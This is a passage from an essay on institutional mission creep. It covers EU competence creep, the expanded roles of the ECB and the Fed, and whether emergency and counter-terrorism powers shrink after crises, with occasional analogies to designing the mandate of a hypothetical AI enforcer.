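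The founding of the EEC is good evidence against the idea that integration spilled over from coal and steel. Spillover would most likely have reached transport and nuclear energy next, because they had the closest links to coal and steel. But Moravcsik (2005), in *The European Constitutional Compromise and the neofunctionalist legacy*, points out that plans for those two fields soon stalled while the common market succeeded. Jean Monnet, who had inspired the coal and steel community, disliked the common market plan so much that he begged other leaders to abandon it. Most of the post-war shift towards trade between industrial countries also happened before the EEC had finished cutting its tariffs. Governments therefore had a reason to want a common market whether or not they already shared a coal and steel authority.

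Moravcsik also disputes a favourite example of an unintended consequence, the EEC's farm subsidies, which were expensive and led farmers to produce too much. He says the politicians who set them knew this would happen, but rejected expert advice because lower subsidies were unpopular, particularly in Germany.

He makes one big exception for the European Court of Justice, whose judges gained important powers that governments hadn't intended to give them. He also credits the Commission with a decisive role in parts of the single market programme of the 1980s. Otherwise, he thinks, scholars keep citing the same few cases in which the Commission got its way. The same bias makes mission creep look more common than it is.

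Neither theory leaves much room for voters. The early neofunctionalists assumed that the public would go along with whatever elites agreed. Hooghe and Marks's *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* (2009) argues that this changed once Europe became an issue in elections and referendums, where national identity matters as well as economic interest. Postfunctionalism can explain why a step that suits both governments and industry may still fail. French and Dutch voters rejected a proposed EU constitution in 2005, and British voters chose to leave the EU in 2016. But public opposition doesn't reliably stop integration. Governments put most of the rejected constitution into the Lisbon Treaty, which they signed in 2007.

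These theories are hard to test against each other, partly because they start from different puzzles. Neofunctionalists ask what mechanisms drive integration, while intergovernmentalists ask why governments' bargains turn out as they do (Hooghe and Marks 2018). Still, each theory implies evidence that historians could look for. If spillover drove a step, the archives should show governments or industries changing their minds because of problems that earlier integration had caused. If governments were in control, their demands should follow changes in the wider economy, and the deal should match what the strongest of them wanted, whatever the Commission proposed. If voters matter, similar economic pressures should lead to different results once a question reaches an election.

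The euro crisis, which began after Moravcsik made these claims, fits parts of all three accounts. Governments had created a shared currency without a rescue fund, so when Greece and others couldn't borrow in 2010, the pressure to create a fund came largely from earlier integration. But the creditor governments, led by Germany, set most of the terms. They built the permanent fund through a treaty outside the EU's legal framework and kept the accompanying EU treaty change small, partly to avoid referendums.

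The theories may also explain different policies. Pollack (1994), in *Creeping Competence*, studied six policy areas and found that regulation, such as environmental law, mostly spilled over from the internal market. Redistributive policies, such as regional aid, were side-payments that governments used to get larger deals through. Research programmes and similar spending came more from the Commission's initiative and from vote trading among governments. If he is right, stopping any one of these causes would have slowed the growth of the EU's powers without ending it.

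### How competence creep works in law

Lawyers call the EU's powers "competences". In *Competence Creep Revisited*, Garben (2017) uses *competence creep* to mean the ways the EU acts where its members have given it no specific power to.

The EU gained some of these powers through a 1971 judgment of the Court of Justice. European countries were negotiating a treaty on working hours for lorry drivers, the European Road Transport Agreement (ERTA). The EEC had recently passed its own rules on drivers' hours, but its founding treaty didn't expressly let it make transport agreements with other countries. The Commission sued the Council, where the member governments meet, for leaving the negotiations to individual states. The Court held that a power to make international agreements could follow from the power to make internal rules. Once the EEC had common rules on a subject, its members could no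 longer sign agreements that affected those rules. The Commission still lost because the talks were too far along to change negotiators, but the principle continued to apply after the case.

This resembles the implied power that the ICJ recognised in 1949, but it took more away from the members. The UN's right to claim compensation didn't stop governments from making their own claims, whereas each new EEC rule could now take away governments' right to negotiate on that subject. The member governments could have overruled the European Court of Justice by amending the treaties. Instead, they wrote a version of the principle into the Lisbon Treaty.

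The treaties also contain a *flexibility clause*, now Article 352, which lets the Council act when one of the EU's objectives requires it and the treaties don't provide the power. Every government must agree, and in the 1970s they did, using the clause for environmental protection and regional aid, among other things. A government could approve a new field of work this way without asking its own parliament to ratify anything.

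In 1996 the Court advised that the Community couldn't use the flexibility clause to join the European Convention on Human Rights, because so large a change needed a treaty amendment. Germany's Constitutional Court later insisted that both houses of the German parliament approve any use of the clause. Garben counted only about 14 laws based on the clause since the Lisbon Treaty took effect in 2009, none very conspicuous. Requiring ministers to seek approval from their national parliaments had restrained use of the clause more than requiring them to agree unanimously.

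Article 114, the *internal-market clause*, is easier to use. It lets the EU replace differing national laws with common ones so that the single market works properly, and it needs only a qualified majority of governments, along with the European Parliament. The clause specifies this purpose but no subject, and nearly any difference between national laws can hinder trade, so it can be used on many subjects. In the same way, if the residents told their guard to keep the corridors clear, he could deal with prams, sofas and parties. For example, the treaties forbid the EU to harmonise national laws under its health powers, but the Court has held that an internal-market law may still affect health.

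Garben thinks people worry too much about laws of this kind, which ministers and elected members of the European Parliament at least vote on. She is more concerned about changes that bypass legislators. In the *Bosman* case, the Court applied the free movement of workers to football and forced the sport to change its transfer system, although several governments argued that sport was a national matter. During the euro crisis, countries that needed rescue loans had to accept detailed conditions on pensions, health care and wages.

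Garben finds that all these forms of competence creep are legal under the Court's current reading of the treaties. She also finds that national governments often welcome them, because a government can then push through a reform at home while claiming that Europe requires it.

### Has it slowed down?

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 created the EU and prepared the way for the euro, but the 1990s brought a backlash against centralisation in Brussels. Pollack (2000), in *The End of Creeping Competence?*, used data on spending and regulation to check whether the backlash had any effect. He found some retrenchment in spending, because the euro's rules limited government deficits, Germany refused to increase its net contribution, and the EU needed money for new members. But the EU kept actively regulating a wide range of subjects. Regulation costs the EU very little, because companies and national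 governments pay most of the cost of complying. Tight budgets therefore restrain the EU less than they restrain the IAEA.

Börzel (2005) found that the EU also expanded a good deal in internal security and defence after Maastricht, but that only internal security came under its supranational procedures. Governments kept firm control of defence.

By 2005 Moravcsik thought that the EU had reached a plateau. He cited studies suggesting that EU legislation made up between 10 and 20 per cent of national rule-making. In 1988 Jacques Delors, then president of the Commission, had predicted that 80 per cent of economic policy-making would be of European origin within ten years. The EU also had fewer than 30,000 employees and accounted for about 2 per cent of public spending in Europe, a smaller presence than talk of a European superstate would suggest.

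His forecast has held up less well. He saw no medium-term prospect of centralising fiscal or defence policy, but the EU has since borrowed hundreds of billions of euros for pandemic recovery and begun lending money for weapons. National governments approved both and have kept control of their own taxes and armies, so he could still argue that they remain in charge.

### Tobacco, yellow cards and minimum wages

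In 1998 the EU used the internal-market clause to ban nearly all tobacco advertising. Germany, which had voted against the ban, challenged it, and the Court annulled the ban in 2000. The judges said the clause gave the EU no general power to regulate the market, and that a law based on it had to remove real obstacles to trade or noticeable distortions of competition. Banning advertisements on café ashtrays and parasols did not make cross-border trade easier.

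The *Tobacco Advertising* judgment showed legislators how to stay within the clause, although it looked like a serious limit. In 2003 the EU passed a narrower ban that covered newspapers, radio and the internet, and the Court upheld it in 2006 against another German challenge. Under the same clause, the Court also accepted a network security agency, price caps on mobile roaming and a ban on menthol cigarettes. The legal scholar Stephen Weatherill called the case law a "drafting guide". Germany's first case led to a narrower advertising ban, but legislators could usually satisfy the Court by explaining more carefully how a law would help trade.

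The Lisbon Treaty gave national parliaments a way to object earlier. Under the *principle of subsidiarity*, the EU should act only where member states can't achieve the objective well enough themselves. Parliaments have eight weeks to object to a proposal on this ground, and each has two votes. If the objections reach a third of the votes, or a quarter for some police and justice matters, the Commission must review the proposal, though it may decide to keep it. People call this a "yellow card", and parliaments have shown three:

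- In 2012 they objected to a proposal on the right to strike. The Commission withdrew it but denied that it had breached subsidiarity, saying instead that the proposal lacked political support.
- In 2013 they objected to a European prosecutor's office for fraud against the EU budget. The Commission kept the proposal, and a smaller group of countries agreed to create the office in 2017.
- In 2016 they objected to new pay rules for workers whose employers post them temporarily to another EU country. The Commission kept that proposal too. It became law in 2018, and the Court rejected challenges from Hungary and Poland two years later.

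Only one of the three proposals failed, and it might have failed anyway. It was a response to two rulings from 2007, *Viking* and *Laval*, in which the Court had let companies challenge strikes and other union action that restricted their freedom to do business across borders. Those rulings remained after the proposal failed. Garben notes that legislators have been unable to settle the issue since, partly because of the national parliaments' opposition. A check that applies only to new laws can leave in place powers that judges have already created.

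A national parliament can also challenge a law in court after it has passed. None did so until a minority of members of the French National Assembly used the procedure against EU rules for relocating asylum seekers. Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta, who advises the judges, recommended rejecting the challenge in June 2026, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-553/24* (2026). She thought the EU should give specific reasons for acting, beyond a wish to harmonise laws, and that it had done so here. She also argued that parliaments may use this procedure only for complaints about subsidiarity, not to argue that the EU has no power over a subject at all.

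Denmark had a little more success over minimum wages. The treaties let the EU support its members' efforts on working conditions, but not on pay or the right of association. In 2022 the EU nevertheless passed a directive on adequate minimum wages. Denmark asked the Court to annul all of it, but in November 2025 the Court annulled only two provisions. One listed criteria that countries with a legal minimum wage had to consider when setting it. The other stopped those countries from lowering a minimum wage that they adjusted automatically through indexation.

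The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-19/23* (2025) upheld the rest of the directive because the exclusion covers only "direct interference" in pay. Many rules on working conditions affect pay in some way, so a broader exclusion would have left the EU with little power over working conditions. This argument is reasonable, but it shows how much a plain exclusion can depend on interpretation. The founders of an AI enforcer could likewise forbid it to interfere in domestic politics, and someone would still have to decide which kinds of interference were direct enough to count.

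### Defence loans under Article 122

The current dispute is about Article 122, which lets the Council take economic measures in a spirit of solidarity, particularly when supplies of energy or other products run short. A qualified majority of governments can approve these measures, and the European Parliament has no vote. The EU used the article to set up its pandemic recovery fund in 2020 and to take emergency energy measures in 2022. Verfassungsblog (2025) describes a trend towards relying on emergency powers without parliamentary involvement. In December 2025 the Council used the article to keep Russian central bank assets frozen with no fixed end date, which removed the need for governments to renew the freeze unanimously every six months.

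The defence loans come from Security Action for Europe (SAFE), which the Council adopted in May 2025. It offers member states up to €150 billion in optional loans, mainly to buy weapons together. The European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE) through the reinforcement of European defence industry* reports that the Parliament sued over the legal basis that August but asked the Court to keep the scheme's effects in place for the time being. According to Eunews, the Commission maintains that Article 122 is the "sole and appropriate legal basis".

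Chieze, in *The European Parliament's Challenge to SAFE*, argues that the scheme falls between emergency aid and ordinary industrial policy, which has its own article in the treaties. She expects the Court to uphold it, but sees the case as a sign that emergency procedures are becoming normal. Russia's war in Ukraine is an emergency, but it had been going on for more than three years by then, which makes it harder to explain why there was no time to involve the Parliament.

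On the four-question test, the treaty amendments are clearly legitimate, and the ERTA principle became legitimate once governments put it in a treaty. The flexibility clause comes close, since every government had to agree each time. Article 114 is more doubtful, because a majority can use it to stretch a mandate that the members may change only unanimously. SAFE has the same problem with approval, though the governments did vote openly. Its purpose has moved some way from supply shortages, and loans that last for decades are hard to undo. Because the Parliament was excluded, the safeguards also didn't grow with the power, which puts SAFE closer to mission creep than most of what the EU did under the flexibility clause.

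## Why do central banks take on more than price stability?

The European Central Bank (ECB) has a clearer job than the rest of the EU. The treaties make price stability its primary objective, and it measures its success against a single target of 2 per cent inflation a year. Governments may not give it instructions. If any narrow mandate can keep an independent body of experts from expanding its role, this one should, because anyone can look up the inflation rate.

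Since 2008 the European Central Bank and the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) have bought trillions of euros and dollars of government bonds. The Fed has also lent to ordinary companies and offered loans to states and cities, and both have worked on climate risk. Central banks usually control inflation by changing a short-term interest rate. A higher rate slows price rises by discouraging borrowing and spending. This works well only if commercial banks pass the change on to their customers, financial markets function, and the rate isn't already close to zero. After 2008 each of these conditions failed somewhere, and the central banks concluded that they couldn't control prices without first fixing other problems.

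### Gauweiler and the bonds nobody bought

In 2012 investors worried that the euro might break up, and they demanded much higher interest from governments such as Spain's and Italy's. In July the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro, though he began the sentence with "within our mandate". In September the ECB announced Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT), a programme under which it could buy the bonds of governments that had accepted the conditions of a euro-area rescue fund. It set no limit in advance on how much it could buy.

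The treaties forbid the ECB to lend to governments or buy bonds directly from them, but it may buy bonds from investors. It argued that OMT was monetary policy because the interest rate on a government's bonds affects what banks in that country charge households and companies. Fear of a break-up of the euro had pushed those rates up, so cuts in the ECB's own rate did little for borrowers in the worst-hit countries. Buying bonds would remove this extra interest, so that the ECB's rate would again affect borrowers across the euro area and the ECB could keep prices stable.

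Several groups of Germans challenged the programme, one of them with more than 11,000 signatures. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court referred the question to the European Court of Justice, its first such referral (Hinarejos, 2015). In *Gauweiler and Others* (2015), the European Court of Justice accepted the ECB's reasoning. The judges observed that the treaty doesn't precisely define monetary policy, so they looked mainly at the programme's objective.

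Under this test, if the rescue fund buys a Spanish bond to keep the euro area stable, that is economic policy, which is mostly a matter for national governments, but if the ECB buys the same bond to make its interest rate effective, that is monetary policy. Like the EU's internal-market clause, the test limits the purpose of a measure much more than its subject. The judges also allowed the ECB "broad discretion" on technical questions, though it had to examine the facts carefully, give reasons and go no further than necessary.

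The ECB had not bought any bonds under OMT by the time of the judgment. The announcement alone had calmed investors. A case note on the judgment, *Outright Monetary Transactions and the stability mandate of the ECB*, argues that the debt crisis had forced the currency union to adopt a wider idea of stability that covered the financial system as well as prices.

### Weiss and the German reply

By 2015 inflation and the ECB's interest rate were both near zero. To push inflation back up, the ECB started buying government bonds from across the euro area, in proportion to each country's share of the ECB's capital. It planned to run this Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP) until September 2016 but kept extending it. The total reached about €1.5 trillion by May 2017 and €2.1 trillion by November 2019.

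German complainants went back to court, and in *Weiss* the European judges sided with the ECB again. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The ECB’s PSPP programme for the purchase of government bonds on secondary markets* (2018) summarises their reasons. A central bank can't change inflation without affecting the rest of the economy, so a ban on measures with foreseeable economic side effects would stop it from doing its job. The judges also accepted the inflation target, although the treaties mention only price stability and the central banks themselves had defined this in 2003 as inflation below, but close to, 2 per cent. Van der Sluis (2019) read *Weiss* as a further sign that the Court was unwilling to review the ECB strictly.

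In May 2020 the German judges refused to follow the ruling and declared that the ECB had exceeded its powers, and that the European Court had exceeded its own by approving the programme. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), the ECB had not shown that it weighed its inflation goal against the effects on savers, tenants, weak companies and government budgets. The judges feared that the European Court's light review would allow the ECB "to gradually expand its competences on its own authority". Unless the ECB produced a proper assessment within three months, the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, would have to leave the programme and plan to sell its bonds.

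The ruling changed very little, mainly because the fault was easy to correct. As Just Money points out, the judges had found only that the ECB failed to justify the PSPP properly, not that the programme could never be monetary policy, so the ECB could remedy the fault with a review. The ECB's governors discussed the programme's costs and benefits in early June. The Bundesbank passed the relevant documents, some classified, to the finance ministry, which forwarded them to parliament. On 2 July a large majority in parliament declared itself satisfied.

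Some of the complainants asked the German court to enforce its 2020 judgment. The court dismissed their applications in 2021 as inadmissible because they went beyond what the judgment had decided, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Unsuccessful applications for an order of execution relating to the judgment* (2021). It added that the applications would have failed anyway, because the government and parliament had wide latitude in deciding how to comply. The European Commission had started legal action against Germany over the judgment but dropped it after the German government formally recognised the primacy of EU law, according to EU Law Live's *PSPP*. The judgment didn't cover the separate bond purchases the ECB began during the pandemic.

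In *An Assessment of the Judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court of Germany*, Nicolaides (2020) called the German test of proportionality new and impossible to meet. It is hard to say how many euros of lost savings would outweigh a tenth of a percentage point of inflation. But the German judges found a weakness in the European Court's approach. A bank that writes careful explanations will rarely lose if judges look mainly at a measure's stated purpose and then trust the bank's view of whether the measure serves it.

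### The Fed's emergency lending

The Fed never had price stability as its only goal, since Congress also requires it to pursue maximum employment. Central banks have also long acted as a *lender of last resort*, providing cash to sound banks during a panic. Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, added during the Depression, lets the Fed lend more widely in "unusual and exigent circumstances".

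According to the Congressional Research Service (2020), the Fed used its emergency lending power in 2008 to extend its traditional role as lender of last resort from banks to the whole financial system, for the first time since the Depression. It also rescued individual firms, including the insurer AIG. Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which kept the power but required the Fed to get the Treasury secretary's approval and to lend through programmes open to many borrowers.

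In March and April 2020 the Fed went well beyond finance, announcing programmes to buy company bonds and to lend to medium-sized businesses, states and cities. Congress provided at least $454 billion to support this kind of lending. The Treasury used some of that money to cover possible losses, which let the Fed promise much more than Congress had provided. For example, Labonte, in *Federal Reserve*, lists $75 billion of Treasury money behind up to $750 billion of corporate bond purchases. The announced limits were $600 billion for the Main Street programme of business loans and $500 billion for states and cities. A smaller programme for consumer and business credit brought the total to $1.95 trillion.

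By mid-November 2020 the Fed had used only about $24 billion of it, or just over 1 per cent, according to *Federal Reserve Facilities*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditor. The summary site Legis1 puts the eventual total at about $41 billion.

The amount lent is a poor measure of how far the Fed's role had grown. The corporate bond programme worked a lot like OMT. Once investors knew that the Fed would buy company bonds, they were willing to buy them too, and large companies could borrow privately. Low use didn't always mean success, though. Only two borrowers, Illinois and New York's transit authority, used the programme for states and cities, partly because its terms were unattractive to anyone who could borrow elsewhere. Investors also now know what the Fed may do in the next crisis.

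The programmes closed quickly, but their old loans took longer to clear. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin refused to extend the programmes past the end of 2020, although the Fed wanted to keep them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Treasury and Federal Reserve Financial Assistance in Title IV*, Congress then took back $429 billion and restricted the Fed's ability to reopen the programmes for corporate bonds, local governments and Main Street. GAO was still examining Main Street loans in January 2026, according to its *Federal Reserve Lending Programs* (2026), and the Fed planned to keep monitoring the programmes until they held no loans or other assets.

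### Two retreats

New Zealand pioneered inflation targeting with a 1989 law that made price stability its central bank's main goal. A Labour-led government added a second goal, supporting "maximum sustainable employment", which took effect in 2019. A coalition led by the National Party removed the employment goal in December 2023, arguing that the bank should concentrate on inflation.

Inflation in New Zealand reached 7.3 per cent in 2022, which made the central bank's second goal, employment, easy to blame. That goal probably contributed little, because inflation in the euro area went above 10 per cent that year and the ECB had no such goal. But New Zealand is a good example of a mandate growing and shrinking openly. Parliament could change the goal with an ordinary law, whereas every EU member state would have to ratify a similar change to the ECB's treaty mandate. Arguments about the ECB's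 job therefore tend to become arguments about what the existing words mean.

The Fed's retreat on climate was less formal. In December 2020 it joined the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors that shares research on climate risk. Its chair, Jerome Powell, said in 2023 that the Fed would not become a "climate policymaker". In January 2025, three days before Donald Trump returned to office, the Fed left the network, saying that the group's work had broadened into issues outside the Fed's statutory mandate. The Fed could leave easily because membership had given it no new powers. The timing makes it hard to tell whether the Fed was correcting its own mission creep or, like the IMF a few months later, adjusting to a new administration.

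### Fixing the goal without fixing the means

Suppose the residents set their bicycle guard a target of no more than two stolen bicycles a year. They can now judge his work easily, and he can't claim success for ticketing cars if bicycles keep disappearing. But they haven't said whether he may install cameras or search bags. If a gang moves into the area and his usual rounds stop working, the target gives him a reason to do both.

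An inflation target defines success and makes failure hard to hide, but it leaves open which assets the bank may buy, how many, and who may lose money as a result. The ECB doesn't even have a fixed deadline for returning inflation to 2 per cent, as it aims to do so over "the medium term". Officials at the ECB and the Fed also chose the number themselves. A precise goal can push a central bank to use more tools than a vague one would, because a bank that is missing its target has to explain why it hasn't tried everything. An AI enforcer told to keep the yearly risk of a man-made pandemic below one in a million would have an equally precise goal, and it could still need to search a great many laboratories.

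In *Unelected Power* (2018), Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues that legislators should give a task to an independent agency only if they can state the goal clearly, the public broadly agrees on it, and politicians would otherwise be tempted to break their promises. The agency's tools should also be likely to work, and its officials shouldn't have to make big choices about values or about who gets what. Price stability fits these conditions well. For instance, politicians can be tempted to cut interest rates before an election even if that causes inflation later.

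Tucker also wants the law to set out the agency's purpose, its powers and their limits, who makes decisions, and by what procedure. The agency should publish the principles it will follow when using its discretion, and be open enough for legislators to judge whether the whole arrangement still works. Everyone should know in advance what happens in an emergency that the agency's normal powers can't handle.

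The ECB did worst on the rule about emergencies. In 2012 it had no procedure for asking elected politicians whether it should go further, so it had to decide based on its existing mandate. Section 13(3) comes closer to what Tucker wants, because the Treasury secretary must approve each programme. But lending to local governments and ordinary businesses means choosing who gets help, a kind of choice he would leave to politicians.

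### Mission creep, or new tools for an old job?

Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary who accused the IMF of mission creep, has made the same complaint about the Fed. In *The Fed's 'Gain of Function' Monetary Policy*, he compared its bond-buying to a laboratory experiment that escapes, and called for simple tools and a narrow mandate. A longer version of the essay drew on the policy analyst Karen Petrou's work to argue that the Fed had worsened inequality by trying to raise asset prices. Kevin Warsh, a Fed governor from 2006 to 2011, complained in an April 2025 speech that the Fed had strayed into climate and social questions, and that its bond purchases had made it easier for Congress to overspend.

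Central bankers reply that their goals are the same and only the tools have changed. The ECB (2015) welcomed the *Gauweiler* ruling as confirmation that OMT was within its powers. In October 2025, Powell defended the Fed's bond purchases as a necessary tool when interest rates are near zero, though he conceded that, with hindsight, the Fed could have stopped buying sooner during the pandemic. Jonathan Levin wrote in a column carried by Newsday that Bessent was making the Fed a scapegoat for nearly every American economic problem of the past two decades. The administration also wanted lower interest rates at the time, so principle was not its only reason for wanting a narrower Fed.

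Both sides have a point, because a central bank's means can expand greatly while its goal stays the same. On the four-question test, the Fed's 2020 lending was legitimate, since Congress funded much of it and later ended it. The ECB's purchases are harder to judge. They had a plausible link to price stability, but the states that could change the treaty never openly approved them, and the ECB produced the assessment the German judges wanted only after five years of buying. OMT looks like tolerable initiative, while the PSPP came nearer to mission creep as it grew.

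The purchases have also been slow to reverse. The Fed held about $900 billion in assets before the 2008 crisis and nearly $9 trillion at the peak in 2022. It stopped shrinking its holdings in December 2025, when it still held around $6.5 trillion.

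## Do emergency and counter-terrorism powers shrink when the crisis passes?

The Fed closed its pandemic lending programmes within months but has been slow to reduce its bond holdings. The economist Robert Higgs would have expected something like the second result. His history of American government, *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), argues that the state grows abruptly in a war or depression and afterwards shrinks only part of the way back, like a ratchet. Suppose residents let their guard search bags until the police catch a gang of bicycle thieves. If he is still searching the larger bags a year after the arrests, his powers have shrunk but remain greater than they were before the thefts.

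In an interview quoted in the Ron Paul Institute's *Coronavirus Crackdowns and the Ratchet Effect* (2021), Higgs said that government shrinks after a crisis, but not to the level "it would have reached if the crisis had not occurred". A government that was already growing would be larger ten years later anyway, so comparing its size before and after a crisis isn't enough to show that the crisis had a lasting effect. The F. A. Hayek Program explains that, in Higgs's account, a crisis alone isn't sufficient, and whether the growth lasts depends on the prevailing ideology.

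The hypothesis would be doubtful if powers regularly returned to that baseline, or if governments grew just as much without crises. The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Econlib (2014), raised the second objection by pointing out that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, yet built one of the largest governments in the developed world relative to its economy. Higgs complained in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* that critics treated his idea as a theory of spending alone and rejected it because it didn't fit every country. He was right that a government can gain power without spending more. But if the hypothesis allows any number of exceptions, no evidence could count against it.

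Legal powers are easier to track than the size of government because each one has a starting date. We can check which of the powers a government gained in an emergency it still has.

### Ninety-one American emergencies

In 1973 a US Senate committee found four national emergencies still in force, including one that Franklin Roosevelt had declared during the banking crisis of 1933, according to Little, writing for History.com. Congress ended all four with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. The Act requires a president to announce an emergency publicly and renew it each year or let it lapse, and it allows Congress to vote to end it. *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*, published in The Preamble, points out that other laws, rather than the Act, determine which powers an emergency brings.

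The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 declarations between November 1979 and January 2026. Going by its record of renewals, at least 47 were still in force in June 2026. The oldest of these dates from the Iran hostage crisis, and another is the emergency George W. Bush declared three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term between 1981 and January 2025, according to The Spokesman-Review, while Donald Trump declared 11 in little more than a year after returning to office.

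These figures overstate the ratchet. Most of the emergencies exist because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) requires a president to declare one before freezing foreign assets or blocking trade. The emergency over Belarus, for example, is in practice a sanctions policy, and the reasons for the sanctions may well persist. Presidents have also ended many emergencies. Only six of the 28 they declared before 2000 are clearly still in force.

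But some of those endings changed little. In 1994, Bill Clinton folded earlier emergencies about weapons proliferation into a broader one that is still in force. Presidents used six of the 91 declarations, all titled "Continuation of Export Control Regulations", to keep export rules going when the ordinary law had lapsed. Congress passed a new export law in 2018, but presidents have kept renewing the most recent of these emergencies, declared in August 2001.

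Congress has rarely been able to end an emergency against a president's wishes. The 1976 Act let it do so without the president's signature, but the Supreme Court ruled such votes unconstitutional in 1983, so Congress now needs either the president's agreement or a two-thirds majority in both houses. It voted twice to end Trump's 2019 emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions, according to POGO's *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*. The COVID-19 emergency is the only one on the Brennan Center's list that Congress ended. President Biden signed the resolution in April 2023, but he already planned to let the emergency expire a month later.

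### Tariffs under an emergency law

In 2025 Trump became the first president to use IEEPA to impose tariffs. He declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and put tariffs on imports from nearly every country. The Supreme Court ruled six to three in February 2026 that the Act did not allow this (Hickey 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). IEEPA lets the president "regulate" imports, but the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress, and the Court held that a power to regulate does not necessarily include a power to tax (Paul, Weiss, *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*).

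By the time the Court ruled, the government had collected more than $130 billion. Within hours of the ruling, it imposed replacement tariffs under another law, according to Leadership Now Project's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. That law caps tariffs at 15 per cent and limits them to 150 days unless Congress extends them, so the ruling did narrow the president's power. But the Court didn't end the underlying emergency, and a month later Trump renewed the emergency over trade deficits.

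### France's state of emergency

On 13 November 2015, gunmen and suicide bombers killed 130 people in and around Paris, and the government declared a state of emergency under a law passed during the Algerian War. The law allowed the authorities to search homes and put people under house arrest without asking a judge first. Parliament extended the emergency six times, and police carried out more than 4,000 searches.

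Officials soon used these powers for other purposes. Before the Paris climate summit that December, they put about two dozen environmental activists under house arrest. France's highest administrative court allowed this, partly because police who were busy with the terrorist threat might not have been able to cope with violent protests as well. This argument connects almost any disorder to terrorism, because responding to disorder takes up officers' time.

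The emergency ended in November 2017, just as a new law put milder versions of its main powers into ordinary law. The authorities can still search a home outside a criminal investigation, but only to prevent terrorism and with a judge's approval. They can confine a suspect to his town, though no longer to his house. These powers were due to expire at the end of 2020, but Parliament extended them and then made them permanent in 2021.

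The powers fell partway back but stayed above their 2015 level, which is close to what Higgs described. It is less certain that they are higher than they would have been without the attacks, because France had passed several new terrorism laws in the decades before 2015 and might have adopted some of these powers anyway.

### Why the WHO kept some powers and lost others

In *Emergency Powers of International Organizations* (2019), the political scientist Christian Kreuder-Sonnen examines whether emergency measures taken by the Security Council, the EU and the WHO outlasted the crises that prompted them. He finds that some became normal while others met effective resistance. The WHO is the most useful comparison because both happened there.

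During the SARS outbreak of 2003, the WHO advised travellers to avoid places including Toronto, and its head publicly criticised China for withholding information. The WHO's rules gave it no clear power to do either. The outbreak ended within months, and in 2005 governments rewrote the International Health Regulations to include much of what the WHO had improvised, along with a formal power to declare a global health emergency.

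In 2009 the WHO declared H1N1 influenza a pandemic. The illness was mild for most people, and governments were left with vaccine they didn't need. Critics objected that the WHO had kept its emergency advisers' names secret and that some experts involved in its pandemic planning had ties to drug companies. The WHO later revised its system of pandemic phases and began publishing its emergency advisers' names.

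Kreuder-Sonnen argues that whether an organisation keeps its emergency powers depends on the debate after the crisis. The powers tend to stay if its defenders can persuade people that the measures were necessary and proportionate, but members have a reason to rein it in if critics can make the response look excessive. The Security Council's terrorism blacklist fits this explanation fairly well. Cases like Yassin Kadi's made the list look unjust, and the Council accepted an Ombudsperson but kept the list.

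This explanation is hard to test, because the obvious way to tell which side had the more persuasive argument is to see which side won. It also suggests that people may judge emergency powers by how frightening the crisis looks in hindsight. If an AI enforcer stopped an engineered plague in the laboratory, the public would never experience the plague, and the enforcer's intrusions might look excessive even if they had been necessary.

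### Drug searches under the Patriot Act

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the 2001 attacks. Section 213 lets investigators search a building and tell the owner later, under a delayed-notice or "sneak and peek" warrant. According to the federal courts' yearly figures, investigators made 3,970 requests for new warrants or extensions in fiscal year 2010, of which 37 (0.9 per cent) concerned terrorism. In 2013 they made 11,129 requests, of which 51 (0.5 per cent) concerned terrorism. Most of the rest were for drug cases.

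Section 213 never limited delayed-notice warrants to terrorism, and some courts had allowed delayed notice before 2001. Police who used these warrants for other purposes were therefore using a general power that Congress had granted, not repurposing a counter-terrorism power. But politicians had presented the law as a response to terrorism, and the public thought the mandate was much narrower than it was.

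### The telephone records programme

Section 215 of the same Act let the FBI ask the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. From 2006 the court accepted that nearly every American's phone records were relevant, on the grounds that the government needed the whole collection to find the few that mattered. The National Security Agency (NSA) received the numbers, times and lengths of calls, but not what people said.

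Congress renewed section 215 in 2010 and 2011. The Justice Department had prepared a classified description of the programme for legislators, but in 2011 the House intelligence committee didn't pass it on to the rest of the House before the vote. Many members therefore renewed the power without knowing how the government was using it. When the NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, James Sensenbrenner, who had introduced the Patriot Act in the House, said Congress had never intended to allow such a programme.

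The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported in 2014 that it could not find a single case in which the NSA's bulk collection of phone records had made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. In May 2015 an appeals court ruled that section 215 of the Patriot Act didn't authorise the programme. Section 215 expired on 1 June, and the next day Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which banned bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies.

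The smaller programme that replaced it didn't last long either. In 2018 the NSA deleted three years of records because companies had sent it some that it had no right to receive. It shut the programme down in early 2019. The Board found that this version had cost $100 million and led to one significant investigation. The legal authority lapsed in March 2020, and Congress never restored it. In this case a security agency's powers did shrink, nearly two decades after the attacks that had justified them.

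### Searches for Americans in foreign intelligence

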